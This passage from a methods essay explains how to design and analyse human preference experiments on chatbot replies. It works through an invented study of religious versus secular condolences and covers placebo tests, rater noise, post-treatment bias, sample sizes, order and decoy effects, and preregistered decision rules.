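Placebo edits can't rule out that raters infer something about the user or the conversation from the religious content. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) is about this problem in political science. Its running example is an experiment on whether people would support attacking a country that is developing nuclear weapons. Calling the country "a democracy" also makes people think it is more likely to be in Europe, so the label's effect isn't just the effect of democracy. Similarly, a rater who reads a religious condolence may assume that the user mentioned church earlier. The rater's choice of that condolence would then show that people want religious comfort for religious users, which is a much weaker finding.

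Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which are questions about things that the attribute wouldn't change in reality. A good question, such as "How likely is it that this user is religious?", concerns a belief that the treatment could plausibly shift and that could affect the outcome. If raters who saw the faith reply answer 60% on average and those who saw the secular reply answer 35%, the two groups were judging replies to different imagined users.

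They also tested three remedies. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Stating a background detail helped with that detail and others closely tied to it, so the researcher could tell raters that the user hasn't mentioned religion. Describing the attribute as the result of chance tended to reduce differences in all background beliefs, so the researcher could say that software picked the source of comfort at random. That might backfire with condolences, since raters may dislike a chatbot that chooses how to comfort people at random.

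### How consistent raters are

Some of the variation in raters' choices has nothing to do with the options. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. With so few comparisons, the overall rate could be from about 57% to 77%.

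To see what 68% implies, suppose every rater has a favourite in each pair but picks it only 80% of the time. Two sessions would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 68%. Under this assumption, a reply that everyone favours wins only 80% of comparisons, and one that nobody favours still wins 20%. If a share f of raters favours a reply, it wins

share of wins = 0.2 + 0.6 × f.

The faith reply's 55% then means that about 58% of raters favour it. The noise also affects the test of additivity. If we convert all three results to the share of raters who favour each option, add the log odds and convert back, the prediction is 39.1% instead of 39.7%. This difference doesn't change the conclusion here, but it could if an option won close to 20% or 80%.

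*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on comparisons where one answer was rated "much" better, because those ratings were more consistent. That makes sense for testing a reward model, but it could distort the result in a study of strangeness. For example, if most raters mildly prefer a reply offering religious comfort and the rest strongly prefer the alternative, dropping the mild preferences would turn a win for the religious reply into a loss.

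Disagreement *between* raters is a different quantity, because two people can disagree and both be perfectly consistent. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had US participants rate pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts, as text or as audio. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. For text, it was 0.241 for a single rater. Averaging the ratings of k people raises it to

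reliability of the average = 0.241k / (1 + 0.241(k − 1)),

or 0.56 for four raters and 0.74 for nine. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that three or four raters give moderate reliability and about nine come close to good. They had screened out offensive and upsetting content, so raters may disagree more about religion and grief.

These figures matter most for a study that tests whether raters prefer one particular condolence to another, since it needs around nine raters for that pair. A study of the average effect of religious framing can use one or two raters per pair if it has many pairs.

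Researchers can measure the noise by repeating perhaps one comparison in ten a few days later and reporting how often raters make the same choice. With 300 repeats, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. This is more useful than recruiting better raters, which probably wouldn't avoid the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in people's ratings of harmful prompts.

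### Prior exposure and delayed re-rating

If raters reject religious condolences because they aren't used to them, reading more of them should make raters reject them less often. The researcher can randomly assign some raters to read 20 religious chatbot condolences over a week and others to read 20 ordinary ones, then have both groups make the same comparison. If the religious reply wins 60% of the time among raters who read religious condolences and 55% among those who read ordinary ones, exposure accounts for the 5-point difference.

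But besides making such replies familiar, reading 20 religious condolences might persuade some raters and bore others, and nearly everyone will guess what the study is about. A third group could read 20 replies about birdsong, gardening and other rare secular comforts. If they accept the faith reply as readily as the first group does, getting used to unusual chatbot replies of any kind is enough to explain the change.

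Asking the same people before and after makes the estimate more precise. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) reran six classic political science experiments in different designs with 13,163 US adults, and they favour measuring the outcome more than once in most cases. Their experiments didn't involve chatbots' answers. With those, raters may remember a short text and repeat their earlier choice to be consistent.

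Delayed re-rating needs a group with no exposure, because noise alone can look like people changing their minds. If 45% of raters reject the faith reply the first time, and everyone picks their favourite 80% of the time, about a quarter of those who rejected it favour it and chose against it by chance. A week later, about 36% of the initial rejecters will pick it even if no one's opinion has changed. A researcher who looked only at this group could easily report that a third of them had got used to religious chatbots. The faith reply's overall share of wins is a safer guide because it stays at 55% in this example, but people who don't return for the second session can still bias it, especially if the religious replies put them off.

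### Asking about familiarity and quality

A simple control is to ask "How familiar did this reply seem?" and "How well written is it?" as well as which reply people prefer. Different people should answer each question, because one person's answers can influence each other, as Hosking and colleagues found when raters also checked for errors. The drawback is that the study then can't show how the answers are related within any one person.

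Some researchers would adjust the preferences statistically for each rater's familiarity score, or keep only the raters who found the option familiar. This can give the wrong answer if the attribute affects familiarity. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the problem using a civics course that aims to raise voter turnout. Suppose the researcher compares turnout only among students who have little interest in politics *after* the course. Those who took it and still aren't interested are the hardest to interest, while the uninterested students who didn't take it include many who would have become interested if they had. The course can then appear to reduce turnout even if it raises it.

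The same thing could happen in the invented study. Suppose 200 raters compare the faith reply with the ordinary one, and another 200 compare the birdsong reply with the same ordinary one. Half of each group are churchgoers, who are warier than the other raters of chatbots that give comfort beyond the usual advice. Among both churchgoers and the other raters, the faith reply does 10 points better than the birdsong reply.

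| Raters | Birdsong reply wins | Faith reply wins | Call the faith reply familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 churchgoers per reply | 30% | 40% | 90% |
| 100 others per reply | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| All | 45% | 55% | 50% |

Within each half, familiarity has no effect on what raters choose. The researcher now keeps only the raters who called the reply they saw familiar. Everyone finds the birdsong reply familiar, so all of its raters remain, and it wins 45%. For the faith reply, 90 churchgoers and 10 others remain, and it wins (36 + 7) / 100, or 43%. The faith reply's 10-point advantage has become a 2-point disadvantage because the adjustment compared a mixed group with one that was 90% churchgoers.

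Adjusting for churchgoing would remove the bias in this example, but real raters also differ in ways nobody has measured. Montgomery and colleagues show that the bias can be of any size and in either direction, and that a larger sample doesn't remove it. They found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had adjusted for, or selected on, something the treatment could have affected.

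Excluding inattentive raters can cause the same problem if the option under test affects who fails the check. Broukhim and colleagues avoided this by putting their attention check, a sensible answer paired with a nonsensical one, before all the other comparisons.

Measuring familiarity before the test avoids the bias, but Blackwell et al. warn that questions asked beforehand can prime people to see the treatment differently, and they cite evidence that some priming effects last for weeks. Asking "How often do you read religious messages?" and then showing a religious condolence reveals what the study is testing. The researcher could ask the question in an earlier survey, among many unrelated ones, or randomly assign half the raters to answer it before the test and half after, to see whether the timing matters.

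Researchers can still use familiarity ratings from a separate group to choose options with similar ratings, because choosing texts in advance doesn't select among the people who later judge them. Randomly assigning exposure is a better way to test whether familiarity changes preferences.

### Written reasons

Raters can also explain their choices. Someone who writes "I don't want a chatbot talking about God" seems to have rejected the content, while someone who writes "I couldn't follow it" seems to have rejected the wording. But people can give convincing reasons even for choices they never made, so these explanations may not show why a rater chose an answer.

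Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified their choices. In four trials per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never noticed. One participant picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". Other justifications matched the original choice, and some were too vague to match either answer. The justifications in unnoticed swaps were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and time taken.

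The page showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare the two again, and some may have noticed the swap without saying so. The experiment shows that a fluent, specific explanation doesn't prove what drove a choice, though it doesn't show that raters' reasons are usually false. Reasons are therefore more useful as a source of hypotheses than as proof. If 30 people write that the faith reply "sounds like a greeting card", the researcher can test a version that sounds less like one.

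The people who sort the raters' reasons should not know which option each rater saw or chose. The study should collect reasons only after each rater's last comparison, or from a separate group of raters, because having to defend one choice may change later ones.

### How many comparisons the study needs

With 400 independent comparisons, the faith reply's 55% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 60%. If its true rate is 55%, a study of that size has only about a 52% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from 50%.

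For an 80% chance, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. The standard error of a share near one half is 0.5/√n, so

0.05 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, which gives n = 28² = 784.

The same method gives the other rows below, except the last, which is the number needed for a 95% interval of ±0.1.

| What the study should detect | Independent comparisons |
|---|---|
| Rare wording wins 35% instead of 50% | about 90 |
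| Faith reply wins 55% instead of 50% | 784 |
| Faith reply wins 55% and birdsong reply 45% | about 390 for each reply |
| Exposure raises the faith reply from 55% to 60% | about 1,530 for each group |
| In rare wording, faith wins 40% and friends 35% | about 1,470 for each reply |
| Departure from additivity, to within 0.1 in log odds | about 4,840 for each of the three options |

Testing additivity takes a large sample because the estimate combines the errors of three results, and the departures from additivity that matter are often small. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that in a balanced experiment, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, detecting it takes 16 (4²) times as many people. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting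 such an interaction, and estimates that do reach significance are on average more than three times too large. If the interaction is as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 4 times as many people. The invented study needs somewhat fewer people than the rule suggests because it assumes a baseline of 50% instead of measuring it.

The table's figures also hold only if every comparison is independent, which is not the case when one person makes several. If the average correlation between two choices by the same rater is ρ and each rater makes m choices, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many comparisons. In the extreme case where each rater favours either faith or friends for every prompt and picks that favourite 80% of the time, ρ is about 0.35. With 20 choices per rater, the 784 comparisons grow to about 6,050, from about 300 people. Having each rater judge both the faith and the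 birdsong replies helps, because a rater's general liking for unusual replies then largely cancels out of the difference between the two results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise uses paired differences in its sample-size formula for comparing two language models on the same questions.

Prompts are also reused across comparisons and, as with templates, adding raters can't make up for having too few prompts. Suppose the effect of religious framing varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log odds. With 20 prompts, that variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 0.09, so even with unlimited raters, the chance of detecting an average effect of 0.20 would be only about 61%. If no rater made more than one comparison, an 80% chance would require about 1,650 comparisons with 60 prompts, or about 1,150 with 100.

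Studies in this field have often been too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) looked at human evaluations of generated text, where the most common design at one 2019 conference used three raters and 100 items. By its estimates, that design could reliably detect only large differences, of about a fifth of the rating scale. It recommends mixed-effects models, which estimate how much raters and items vary as well as the average effect. For the invented study, such a model could be

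log odds of choosing the option = a × content + b × wording + d × content × wording + s × position + rater + prompt.

Content is 1 for faith and 0 for friends, and wording is 1 for rare and 0 for ordinary. The coefficient d measures any departure from additivity between content and wording. Position is +½ if the option appears second and −½ if first. The last two terms let each rater and each prompt differ from the average.

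No simple formula covers all these sources of variation, so it is easier to simulate the study. The researcher assumes true effects and plausible variation, generates artificial choices, analyses them as planned and counts how often the analysis gives the right conclusion. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) did this for pairwise comparisons of 24 systems that turn recordings into sheet music, with 30 comparisons per participant. In the simulation, 80 participants were enough to meet the team's target of a 90% chance of recovering the right ranking. The team then recruited 106.

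### Order and added options

Position can produce an effect as large as the one under study. When Broukhim and colleagues showed answers one after the other, the second got higher ratings, both as text and as audio. If appearing second raises the log odds of winning by 0.20 and the faith reply always appears second, it will win 55% of comparisons even if raters don't care about faith. Showing it first in a randomly chosen half of the comparisons cancels this on average. When both replies are on screen together, the researcher should also randomise which side each is on.

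The study should also randomise the order of the comparisons, so that raters don't see all the odd wording at the end, when they are tired or used to it. No rater should see both the faith and the friends version for the same prompt, because that would make the difference obvious.

An added option can change how people choose between the others, which is a drawback of showing three or four replies at once, as many preference data sets do, even if it may seem efficient. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson in which people split evenly between a cheap, basic camera and a mid-range one. When a second group could also choose an expensive camera, about half still took the mid-range one, and the rest split between the other two. The expensive camera drew its buyers mostly from the cheap one because it made the mid-range camera look like a compromise.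 Adding a long prayer could similarly make the faith reply look moderate.

An option that nobody wants can also affect which of the others people choose. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the decoy effect, in which adding an item that is clearly worse than one of the two originals, but not clearly worse than the other, makes people more likely to choose the one that is clearly better than it. Adding a clumsy religious reply might therefore lead more raters to choose a fluent religious one. Similar options can also split the vote, as *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) points out. If 55% of raters want a religious reply and divide evenly between two equally good ones, each gets 27.5% and the secular reply comes first with 45%.

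The main test should therefore use pairs. A separate experiment can test how the faith reply does in sets of four, with the other three replies drawn at random from the policy. Shares from sets of different sizes or contents aren't comparable.

### Fixing the verdict rule in advance

With several arms, placebos and groups of raters, some comparison will probably support whatever the researcher hoped to find. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suspects that many published interactions come from trying different subgroups until one works. Before collecting any choices, the researcher should therefore write down and date the rule for reaching a verdict. For the invented study, it might read:

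1. Raters accept the religious content if the 95% interval for the faith reply's share of wins, in ordinary wording, lies entirely above 45%. They prefer it if the interval lies entirely above 50%.
2. The preference is for religion in particular if the faith reply also beats the average of ten placebos, again with a 95% interval that excludes zero.
3. Content and wording act independently if the whole 95% interval for the departure from additivity lies between −0.25 and 0.25 in log odds. If the interval crosses either limit, the question stays open.
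4. Ties count as half a win for each side. Only raters who fail the attention check at the start are excluded.

With 784 independent comparisons per option, the interval for the departure from additivity would run from about −0.24 to 0.26. The question would stay open under the third rule, even though the prediction was off by only 0.3 percentage points. Without the rule, a researcher might well have reported that the effects add up.

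The rule also has to specify a scale, because an effect can shrink in percentage points while staying the same in log odds. Simonsohn warns in a Data Colada post that an interaction can even have one sign in log odds and the opposite sign in probabilities.

The rule for deciding whether an effect differs between ordinary and rare wording should require an interval for the *difference* between the two effects. A common mistake is to conclude that they differ because one is statistically significant and the other isn't. With 400 comparisons per option, mentioning faith has an effect of 0.20 in ordinary wording (interval 0.004 to 0.40) and 0.21 in rare wording (−0.07 to 0.50). Only the first interval excludes zero, but this doesn't show that raters' liking for religious comfort disappears outside ordinary English, where the estimate is slightly larger. The interval for the difference runs from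 about −0.34 to 0.36, which includes zero.
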